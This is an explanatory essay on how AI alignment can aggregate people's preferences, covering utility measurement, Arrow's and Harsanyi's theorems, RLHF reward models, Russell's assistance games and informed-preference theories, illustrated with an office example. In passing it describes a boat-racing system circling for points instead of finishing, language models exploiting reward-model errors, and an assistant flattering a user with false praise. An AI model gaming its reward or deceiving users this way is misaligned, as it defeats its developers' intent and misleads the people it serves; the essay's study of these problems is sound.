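# Aggregating Human Preferences for AI Alignment: Informed, Ethical and Fair Alternatives to Preference Satisfaction

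## What it means to align AI with people's preferences

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. "Human values" is too vague to train a machine on, so researchers have mostly used preferences as a more definite substitute. On this view, an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can, and a system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences taken together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach. The paper criticizes the approach but describes it as the dominant practice in alignment, and one that researchers often assume without stating it.

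The approach borrows from the older traditions of economics and utilitarian philosophy. Economists have long explained behaviour by supposing that people choose what they most prefer. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most total good for everyone it affects, and preference utilitarians measure that good by how far people get what they prefer. Alignment researchers who build on preferences inherit both traditions' open problems of how to find out what someone prefers and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

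### Preferences and the evidence for them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that a preference always belongs to somebody, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about Ana and leaves open whether tea is better. A preference also compares options, whereas Ana can like tea without comparing it to anything.

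Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an office and one AI assistant, which writes a summary of the incoming mail every morning. All three get the same summary. It can be brief, detailed, or mixed, with a few lines on most letters and more on the ones that look important.

The assistant could infer what Ana prefers by watching her. On most mornings she reads three lines and closes the summary, which suggests that she prefers the brief version. Economists call this a revealed preference, one inferred from what a person chooses or does. The inference can be wrong, since Ana may just be late for a meeting. The assistant could also ask for her stated preference, the one she reports. This can conflict with her revealed preference, since she might rate the detailed version higher on a feedback form. Asking also covers options that people never get to choose between, such as winning one lottery prize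 rather than another.

Revealed and stated preferences are both evidence of a person's actual preferences, the ones she has now, whatever they are based on. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes informed preferences as the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. Suppose the brief summaries keep leaving out a notice that the office lease is about to lapse, and Ana doesn't know this. If she did, and thought about it, she would want the detailed version, so her informed preference is for detail even though her actual preference may be for brevity. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Someone has to work out what it would be, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to do this.

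Preferences also differ in what they are about. Ana's preference for a brief summary concerns her own working day. If Ben wants Chloe to get brief summaries, he has an external preference, one about what other people do or receive. If he wants this because he would enjoy watching her miss a deadline, his preference is also antisocial, meaning it rests on malice, envy, resentment or sadism. People disagree about whether an AI system should give such a preference any weight.

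### From rankings to numbers

A ranking shows which option a person puts first, but not by how much. Economists represent strength of preference with numbers called utilities. The word once meant quantities of pleasure, but a utility now represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, not what the person feels.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get such numbers from choices between gambles. Chloe, who handles the contracts and needs detail, likes the detailed summary best and the brief one least, so we can assign them utilities of 10 and 0. We then offer her a choice between the mixed summary for certain and a lottery that yields either the detailed or the brief one. If she finds the two offers equally good when the chance of the detailed summary is 60%, the mixed summary has a utility of 6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If she found them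 equally good only at a 90% chance, its utility would be 9.

The method works only for people who can rank every pair of options and whose rankings do not run in a circle. Real people sometimes violate both conditions. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and then no single set of numbers represents her view.

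The 0 and the 10 in Chloe's case are also arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. This does no harm when Chloe is the only person involved, but it matters a great deal when there are three people.

### Adding up three people

Aggregation means using any rule to turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Here are the utilities for everyone in the office, with each person's best option set at 10 and worst at 0.

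| Summary | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Detailed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A rule that adds up utilities picks the brief summary, with a total of 20, and so would a majority vote. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best, which is the mixed summary, since nobody there falls below 6. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is. One way to build such a rule is to take the square root of each number before adding, which shrinks large numbers more than small ones. The brief summary then scores about 6.3 and the mixed one about 7.3, so this rule also picks the mixed summary.

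Doubling all of Chloe's numbers makes the detailed summary worth 20 to her and the mixed one 12. She still ranks the options in the same order and is still indifferent between the mixed summary and a 60% chance of the detailed one. But the totals are now 20 for brief, 24 for mixed and 20 for detailed, so mixed has the highest total instead of brief. Which set of numbers is right depends on whether Chloe would gain more from a better summary than Ana and Ben would lose. That is an interpersonal comparison, and no amount of data about Chloe's own gambles can settle it.

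Setting everyone's best option at 10 also compares people's welfare, and the comparison is debatable, even though it looks neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. It isn't obvious that a planner can fairly treat the two as equally well off when each has what he wants.

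Adding up utilities requires comparing the sizes of people's gains and losses. Maximin requires only judging who is worse off than whom. The square-root rule requires both kinds of comparison, along with a zero point that means the same for everyone.

Working with rankings alone offers little way around these problems, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951. He asked for a rule that accepts any combination of individual rankings, returns a consistent ranking for the group, and follows the group whenever it is unanimous. He also required the rule to order any two options solely by how people rank those two, and to let no single person decide every case. With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. If comparisons between people are allowed, some rules do meet them, including the sum and maximin.

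### How developers train on preferences

The main method for training AI on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between the model's answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

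Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second reply, and that judgement is one data point.

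The reward model gives every answer a score, and a formula links the scores to the comparisons. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding five points to every answer would leave the predictions unchanged. In the last step, developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model makes mistakes and a language model trained too hard on its scores will learn to exploit them.

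The comparisons come from many people, but the reward model gives each answer just one score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Suppose that in the office above, Ana and Ben always choose the brief summary and Chloe always chooses the detailed one. A reward model trained on their choices would score the brief summary about 0.7 points higher. It would give the same lead if all three wavered and each chose the brief summary two times in three, so the scores don't show whether a minority firmly disagrees or everyone is unsure. When raters truly disagree, training a reward model therefore aggregates their preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that this closely resembles a known voting rule, though few developers set out to choose one.

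Developers no longer shape a model's behaviour through RLHF alone. Lambert now places it alongside training on example instructions and training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies also combine preferences with other targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that paid workers still help improve the models by selecting the answers they prefer, while the training as a whole aims at values the company has set out in a written constitution.

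### Six things an AI system could align with

Preferences are one possible target among several. The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up the list that many later writers start from. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six:

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: the system does what the person meant by the instruction.
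3. Revealed preferences: the system does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
4. Informed preferences: the system does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interests: the system does what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: the system does what it morally ought to do, as the person or their society defines it.

Gabriel considers each option in turn, looking for a target without serious faults. A system that follows instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. In a boat-racing game, developers trained a system to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid this, but people can intend things that are misinformed or harmful. Gabriel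 thinks interests are a better target, but they leave out what a person is entitled to do (stealing may be in my interest) and do not settle conflicts between different people's interests. Gabriel settles on values, in the form of moral principles.

His list mostly concerns one person and one AI system. When many people are involved, a developer who has picked a target still has to decide how to combine what different people want, or what is good for them. The list also has no separate item for what a person would prefer if they gave everyone's interests equal weight. Such ethical preferences lie somewhere between the fourth and sixth items.

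### Two complaints and five positions

Most of the debate about preference satisfaction concerns two objections. The first is that preferences, at least the ones developers can observe, are an inaccurate guide to what people want. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and Gabriel adds that people in poor circumstances may learn to want less. The second is that total satisfaction doesn't reflect how satisfaction is shared. The brief summary scores 20 while leaving Chloe with nothing. An option that gave the three colleagues 7, 7 and 6 would also score 20, so a rule based only on totals would rank them equally.

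The complaints are independent. Knowing exactly what all three colleagues want would not help Chloe, and a fairer rule would not address the lapsing lease. Partly for this reason, the alternatives to simple preference satisfaction lead to different solutions.

The debate has produced five positions. The simplest is that AI should satisfy everyone's preferences, added together with equal weight. Its best-known formal support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A second position also adds preferences together but counts only informed ones, to exclude those based on mistakes. A third, stricter position counts only ethical preferences, which excludes malice and favouritism as well as mistakes. A fourth would make aggregation fairer by taking account of who gains and who loses. The fifth, held by Gabriel and by Tan and colleagues, among others, is that AI should be aligned with principles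 or norms that people can agree on rather than with preferences.

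## The case for satisfying everyone's preferences, added together

People usually know more about their own lives than anyone who might decide for them. This is the most familiar reason to build AI that gives people what they prefer, rather than what its developers think is good for them. When millions of people use the same system, a developer who overrides their preferences imposes one view of a good life on all of them.

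The economist John Harsanyi held a stronger version of this idea, which he called preference autonomy. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in their collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argues that the ultimate test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Among earlier utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure and pain, and G. E. Moore counted states of mind he thought valuable in themselves, such as those involved in friendship and the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi rejects Bentham's test because people want many things besides pleasant feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. Against Moore, he says that people don't live only for such states of mind, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should. Harsanyi made exceptions for preferences that rest on mistakes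 or malice.

Respect for each person's preferences doesn't settle what to do when those preferences conflict. Utilitarians answer that everyone's should count equally, and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive this from the meaning of moral words. According to Hare, anyone who says that something ought to happen is prescribing it for every situation of the same kind, whichever position he might occupy. If Ben thinks the office assistant ought to drop Chloe's work and do his, he must be willing to prescribe the same for a case where he has Chloe's job, deadlines and wishes. Since he has to imagine himself in everyone's position, he must give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. Hare concludes that Ben will favour whatever does the most good in total, measured by what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly.

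Sen and Williams object that adding up preferences ignores people as individuals. They write that individuals matter no more to the total than individual petrol tanks do to a country's petrol consumption. Hare thought that justice between people simply means giving equal weight to their equal interests. He also expected that maximising the total would favour fairly equal shares in practice, because extra money does less for someone who already has a lot, and because large inequalities cause envy and hatred.

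### Harsanyi's theorem

Hare's argument is only as good as his theory of moral language. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which he published in 1955, needs no such theory. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions, where a lottery means any option with an uncertain outcome:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
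2. The overall ranking, the one that society or an AI system acts on, obeys them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking places it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the overall ranking places it strictly higher.

Most of these axioms only restate what measuring Chloe's utilities already required, such as being able to rank every pair of options. The remaining axiom is called independence. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, she must also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, as long as the other 70% has the same outcome in both cases. Anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, which means multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results.

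Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is a positive number that stays the same for every option, and so on for all *n* people.

A two-person example shows why. Suppose Ana wants the assistant to prepare her slides, and Chloe wants it to check a contract. Each gets a utility of 10 if her job gets done and 0 if it doesn't, and neither cares about the other's job. Let U(both), U(slides), U(contract) and U(neither) be the assistant's utilities. We set U(neither) to 0, since the zero point is arbitrary.

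The assistant could toss a coin and do both jobs on heads and neither on tails. It could also toss a coin and do the slides on heads and the contract on tails. Ana has a 50% chance of getting her slides under either plan, so she is indifferent between the plans, and so is Chloe. By the third condition, the assistant must be indifferent too. By the second, it ranks the plans by expected utility, so

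½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(slides) + ½ U(contract),

and therefore U(both) = U(slides) + U(contract). Doing both jobs is worth exactly as much as the two jobs taken separately, with no bonus for treating the two women alike.

A similar step deals with partial results. If rough slides have a utility of 6 for Ana, she finds them as good as a 60% chance of finished ones. Chloe doesn't care either way, so the assistant must be indifferent too, and it must value rough slides at 60% of finished ones. Its utility therefore rises in a straight line with Ana's, and by the same reasoning with Chloe's, which gives the weighted sum. Both weights are positive because the assistant has to prefer doing one job to doing neither. The general proof works for any number of people and does not need such convenient options.

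The theorem is also an argument against rival rules. Suppose the assistant could do both jobs badly, for a utility of 4 each. Ana and Chloe would both rather toss a coin for one finished job, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But a prioritarian rule that adds up square roots scores the two bad jobs at 2 + 2 = 4 and a single finished job at about 3.2, so it picks the bad jobs. Maximin does the same. Both rules go against the wishes of everyone they are meant to serve. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, draws the general lesson for AI: any alternative to adding up utilities can lead a system to make a choice that is bad for every person. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what people would want after ideal reflection.)

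People who favour these rules can answer that the coin toss is certain to leave one of the women with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third condition when it applies to lotteries. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that breaks this unanimity condition only slightly must still be close to a weighted sum.

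### Why the weights should be equal

The three conditions allow any weights above zero, so the assistant could give Ana a weight of 1 and Chloe a weight of 1,000. Harsanyi first published a separate argument for equal weights in 1953.

He asks us to imagine a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he would be a badly paid official under socialism. Nobody would call this a moral judgement, since it rests on self-interest. Now suppose that someone compares the two systems without knowing what position she would have in either, and assumes that she is equally likely to be anyone. Her own advantage can no longer bias her choice, and Harsanyi thinks that this makes it a moral one. If she is rational, she will pick the system with the highest expected utility. With *n* people, each position has a probability of 1/*n*, so her expected utility is

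(U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ) / *n*,

which is the average utility of everyone in society. As long as the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total.

In the example of the three colleagues, someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe has an expected utility of about 6.7 from the brief morning summary, 6 from the mixed one and 3.3 from the detailed one. She chooses the brief summary and accepts a one-in-three risk of being Chloe, who gets nothing from it. John Rawls later used a very similar thought experiment to argue for maximin, which would favour the mixed summary.

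Harsanyi also gives a shorter argument for the same result. If we add a fourth condition to the theorem, that the formula must treat all individuals alike, the weights have to be equal. This argument is less informative than the one using the imaginary chooser, but it assumes less about what morality is.

### Machines that learn what people prefer

A machine can't apply Harsanyi's formula if it doesn't know anyone's utilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a way for machines to act on people's preferences while still learning what those preferences are. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that AI research has so far followed a "standard model", in which developers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. People are bad at stating objectives completely and correctly, as the developers of the boat-racing system found, and a more capable machine can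 do more damage with a faulty objective.

Russell wants to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Such a machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. This uncertainty is meant to make it easier to control. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine can take this as a sign that it was about to do something the person doesn't want, so it has a reason to let itself be switched off. A machine that is sure of its objective has nothing to learn from the person's action, and so lacks that reason.

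*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a formal model, now known as an assistance game. In each round, a human and a robot both see the state of the world, *s*. The human chooses an action *a*ᴴ and the robot chooses an action *a*ᴿ, and these affect which state comes next. The parameter θ represents the human's preferences. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. After every round both players receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), and both try to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because the reward depends on θ, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it.

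In the paper's example, a human values each paperclip at θ dollars and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At first it considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell works out what she should do if θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth $1.02 and one of each is worth $1.00, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But then the robot would infer that she favours staples and make 90 of them, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00, so it is worth giving up two cents to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent.

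A robot that assumed she was simply making what she liked best would misread her preferences, because she is acting partly to teach it. To infer preferences from behaviour, the robot has to model how people act when they know a machine is learning from them.

For years, researchers could solve such games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers humans whose preferences change from round to round, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on how well any algorithm can learn to assist when later preferences can depend on what has happened in the game so far. This is a serious restriction, because the technology people use does affect what they want.

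The original game also has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of groups with competing aims to later research. According to CHAI (2020), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the model can also describe humanity and its machines if each side is treated as a single player. Russell cites Harsanyi's theorem in his slides for the case of one robot that serves many people. With that theorem, the full position is that the machine learns each person's utilities from their behaviour, adds them together and acts on the total.

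It is less clear who would buy a truly altruistic household robot, a question raised in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. Its owner comes home from work wanting dinner, but someone elsewhere nearly always needs the robot's help more.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's theorem as mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in Harsanyi's formula come from people's choices between lotteries. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure that.

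Suppose we had an independent measure of Chloe's welfare, and it gave her 0 for the brief summary, 36 for the mixed one and 100 for the detailed one. Suppose also that she is cautious and ranks lotteries by the expected square root of her welfare. Her choices would then give her utilities of 0, 6 and 10, the same numbers as before. If everyone is like Chloe, a machine that adds up utilities is adding up the square roots of people's welfare, which is a prioritarian rule. The theorem is as consistent with this rule as with classical utilitarianism.

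Harsanyi replied that people's choices under risk show how much things matter to them. For example, a man might pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The ticket is worth only $1 on average, so he must care at least 1,000 times as much about winning as about losing the $5. Perhaps he needs the money for a deposit on a car and would hardly notice the loss. Similarly, someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university shows how much an education means to him. The argument is persuasive in the cases Harsanyi picked, but less so for a man who buys the ticket because he enjoys the suspense, or for someone like Chloe who is cautious by temperament.

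Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. Earlier utilitarians could say which of two outcomes was better for a person, but it is less clear that what they meant by "welfare" determined whether the step from the brief summary to the mixed one was larger or smaller than the step from the mixed one to the detailed one. If "welfare" never referred to one definite scale, then Harsanyi proposed a way to make it precise and showed what followed, rather than confusing one scale with another. Greaves therefore considers the dispute a matter of words. Sen would disagree, because he believed he could judge such steps by introspection, without lotteries.

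Anyone who builds a machine and accepts the three conditions has to make it rank options by a weighted sum of lottery-based utilities, whatever they call that ranking. But if Sen and Weymark are right, the builder can't claim that the machine maximises total welfare.

### People who disagree about the facts

The coin example assumed that Ana and Chloe agree on the chance of heads. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that the theorem fails when people have different beliefs.

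In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. Both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, because by their own estimates each can expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

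No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. With equal weights, it would split the cake even after seeing its color, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. It would give Alice a whole red cake only if her weight were at least twice Bob's, but then it wouldn't give Bob a whole green one. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to shift towards whoever made the better predictions. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes nine times Bob's, because she gave red a probability of 90% and he gave it 10%. When people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

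A machine with shifting weights would be uncomfortable to live under. It would give less and less weight to people whose predictions kept failing, including some who never had access to good information.

Defenders of fixed weights can question whether Alice and Bob's agreement deserves respect, since each likes the bet only because they think the other is wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On this view, the machine should combine everyone's tastes with its own best estimate of the probabilities. The weights then stay fixed, but the machine will sometimes refuse a deal that everyone involved wants, which is awkward for people who started out by rejecting paternalism.

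### People who can't decide

The theorem also requires that everyone can rank every pair of options, but many people couldn't choose between the pyramids and the panda. Tan and colleagues think the problem gets worse when a machine has to compare options across different people.

One response is to represent an undecided person with several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Economists have been extending results like Harsanyi's to groups of people with gaps in their preferences, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) is part of this work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing such gaps in assistance games. Allowing them gives the machine less guidance. If Ana can't rank two options, the combined ranking may not rank them either,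 and the machine has to choose between them on some other basis.

### Comparing one person with another

Even when everyone's preferences are complete, "equal weights" has no meaning until Ana's and Chloe's utilities are on a common scale, because doubling all of Chloe's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight. Greaves agrees with Harsanyi's critics that the theorem alone establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism with unspecified weights.

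It would be convenient if a machine could avoid the problem by using nothing but people's rankings. Suppose the three colleagues rank their summaries like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Mixed | Detailed |
| Ben | Mixed | Detailed | Brief |
| Chloe | Detailed | Brief | Mixed |

Two out of three people prefer brief to mixed, two prefer mixed to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so the assistant has no majority winner to choose.

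Other voting rules avoid the circle, but their choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. In an office of five, suppose three people rank brief first, mixed second and detailed third, while the other two rank mixed first, detailed second and brief third. Mixed wins with 7 points, against 6 for brief and 2 for detailed. If the assistant can no longer write detailed summaries, brief beats mixed by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

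Arrow's theorem implies that no cleverer rule will help, short of letting one person decide every case. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem applies to rules that pick only a winner rather than rank all the options. The underlying problem is that a rule that uses only rankings must treat a mild preference for brief summaries the same as a desperate need for detailed ones.

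Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's. Arrow wanted one rule that would work for any combination of preferences, while Harsanyi takes a single group with fixed preferences and proves that some set of weights must fit the overall ranking. He gives no method for finding new weights when the people or their preferences change. Utilities from lotteries don't supply one by themselves, because Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's.

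Supporters of adding up preferences therefore have to defend these comparisons. Harsanyi points out that people make them all the time. When a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody has to judge who needs it most. We do this by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes, education and background. This is easy to get wrong, as when someone who hates seafood judges how much a fish lover enjoys her dinner. The method also assumes that people react to things in much the same way once we have allowed for their known differences. Harsanyi admits that no observation can test this directly. But he argues that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all, so it makes little sense to reject it only for these comparisons.

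The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. A possible unit, which Ng borrows from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If this unit counts the same for everyone, then people's gains and losses share a scale. This helps with comparisons but makes it harder to answer Sen and Weymark, because it gives them a measure of welfare that does not depend on lotteries.

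Russell's machine faces a further difficulty because it learns about preferences from behaviour, which can't confirm Harsanyi's assumption. A machine could predict every choice that Ana and Chloe will make for themselves and still be unable to determine whose loss is greater. It could learn how people compare one another's losses, but somebody would have to decide whose judgements to trust.

People would also have a reason to mislead the AI. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", whose joys and miseries are so much larger than everyone else's that a utilitarian would give them nearly everything. BBC Science Focus points out that real utility monsters may not exist, but people could pretend to be one to get a larger share. Designers could limit this by scoring everyone's preferences on the same scale from 0 to 10, but then a new font for Ben could count as much as a wheelchair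 ramp for Chloe.

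## The case for counting only informed preferences

People are often wrong about what they want, even when they aren't trying to mislead a machine about it. A machine that adds up everyone's actual preferences includes these mistakes, which is why Harsanyi wanted to count only informed preferences.

### Harsanyi's definition

Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* as the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi calls an actual preference mistaken when it conflicts with these. In his example, a man named Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for drug B, which would do very little for him, because he wrongly believes it is the best. His actual preference for B therefore conflicts with his informed preference for A.

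Ron wants to get well, and he asked for drug B only because he thought it would help. A doctor who thinks he should have drug A disagrees with his request, but she isn't applying her own idea of a good life. The theory's main attraction is that it defines a person's true interests by his own preferences, while leaving out those based on factual mistakes.

Addiction is a harder case, because an addict usually knows the facts. He knows the drug reduces his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family. He also enjoys it, and he knows how unpleasant withdrawal would be. Harsanyi thinks only the addict's own considered judgement can determine what is in his interest. If he reflects carefully and decides he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he gives in nearly every time he feels the urge. Harsanyi looks for some sign that he is serious,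 such as asking a doctor for help. If another addict reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that decision too.

A machine that learned only from behaviour would be wrong about the first addict, because it would count every purchase as evidence that he preferred to keep taking the drug.

Patients who are dying in severe pain usually want strong painkillers, even at the risk of addiction. Sigmund Freud refused them in his last illness, saying he would rather "think in torment" than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi would respect both choices. Two people can know the same facts and still want different things, so a machine can't work out one patient's informed preference from what most well-informed patients choose.

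Harsanyi adds that a preference must be genuine to count, and he excludes two kinds that he calls spurious. Some people wash their hands many times a day for no obvious reason. Harsanyi thinks they are giving in to a compulsion that goes against what they truly want, even if they are acting partly by choice. Other people pretend to like whatever is fashionable until they have convinced themselves, or no longer know what they like.

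The theory also implies that contentment isn't enough. People want to actually be loved and respected, and few would settle for a perfect illusion. If an assistant kept Ben happy by telling him that his colleagues admired his reports when they didn't, it would be satisfying a preference he would drop if he learned the truth. Harsanyi would use a person's own informed preferences to determine how much such mistaken pleasures are worth, but he expects these pleasures to be worth less than ones with some basis in fact.

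### What the filter does to the total

Counting informed preferences can change which option has the highest total. In the office with the shared morning summary, the brief version won with 20 points, but Ana would want the detailed one if she knew about the lease. Suppose that Ben is leaving for another firm next week, so the lease makes no difference to him, and that Chloe wanted the detailed version all along. Their informed utilities might look like this:

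| Summary | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Detailed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The detailed summary now wins, so Ana gets what she would want if she knew about the lease. But Ben now gets nothing, as Chloe did before.

### How much information is enough?

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three theories on which a person's life goes well when her preferences are satisfied. The actual version counts whatever preferences she has. The informed version counts the preferences she is able to form with accurate information and considered judgement. The ideal version counts the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

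The informed and ideal versions both require information and some consistency, such as rankings that don't run in a circle. But the informed version can count preferences that rest on incomplete information or sometimes conflict, and how much a person needs to know can depend on the choice. A list of ingredients might be enough for choosing a sandwich, but choosing an operation would require more information. Harsanyi asked for *all* the relevant information, and Fumagalli illustrates the ideal version with a similar definition that Harsanyi gave in 1982.

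Both versions also have to specify whose life the informed person is choosing for. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know the times. A fully informed version of this person would already know the times and have no wish to look them up, but the actual person still needs to. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a similar point about wine. Someone who had tasted every good wine would want expensive bottles for himself, but his actual, less experienced self wouldn't enjoy them enough to justify the price.

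The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by defining a person's good as what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. Philosophers call this fully informed self an ideal advisor. The informed drinker knows that his actual self can't tell the wines apart, so he recommends the cheap one.

### Comparing lives from the inside

An ideal advisor would have to know what each possible life is like. David Sobel doubted that anyone could, and argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable.

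He starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Chloe wonders whether to become a nun or a trial lawyer. If her advisor tries the law first, the advisor enters the convent with a lawyer's habits and memories, and so never finds out what convent life is like for a woman who went there straight from school. The advisor has the same problem with the law if she tries the convent first.

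Sobel considers a way round this, in which the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. But remembering the convent after a hundred other lives may be very unlike living there. The process might also drive her mad. We could specify that she stays sane, but perhaps only a mind very different from Chloe's could do so, and such a mind would be a poor judge of what is good for Chloe.

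The advisor might also look down on the person she advises. After experiencing perfect knowledge, she might regard Chloe's ordinary life much as we would regard our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Chloe would be better off dead. That judgement would come from the contrast between the two lives, but Chloe's life might be going perfectly well.

Sobel's remaining objection is that people's outlooks change, so Chloe has one advisor for today and another for next year, and they may disagree. Harsanyi answers a related worry about changing desires by counting only the informed preferences a person has at present. That gives a definite answer, but it means that what Chloe would want at sixty matters only if she cares about it now.

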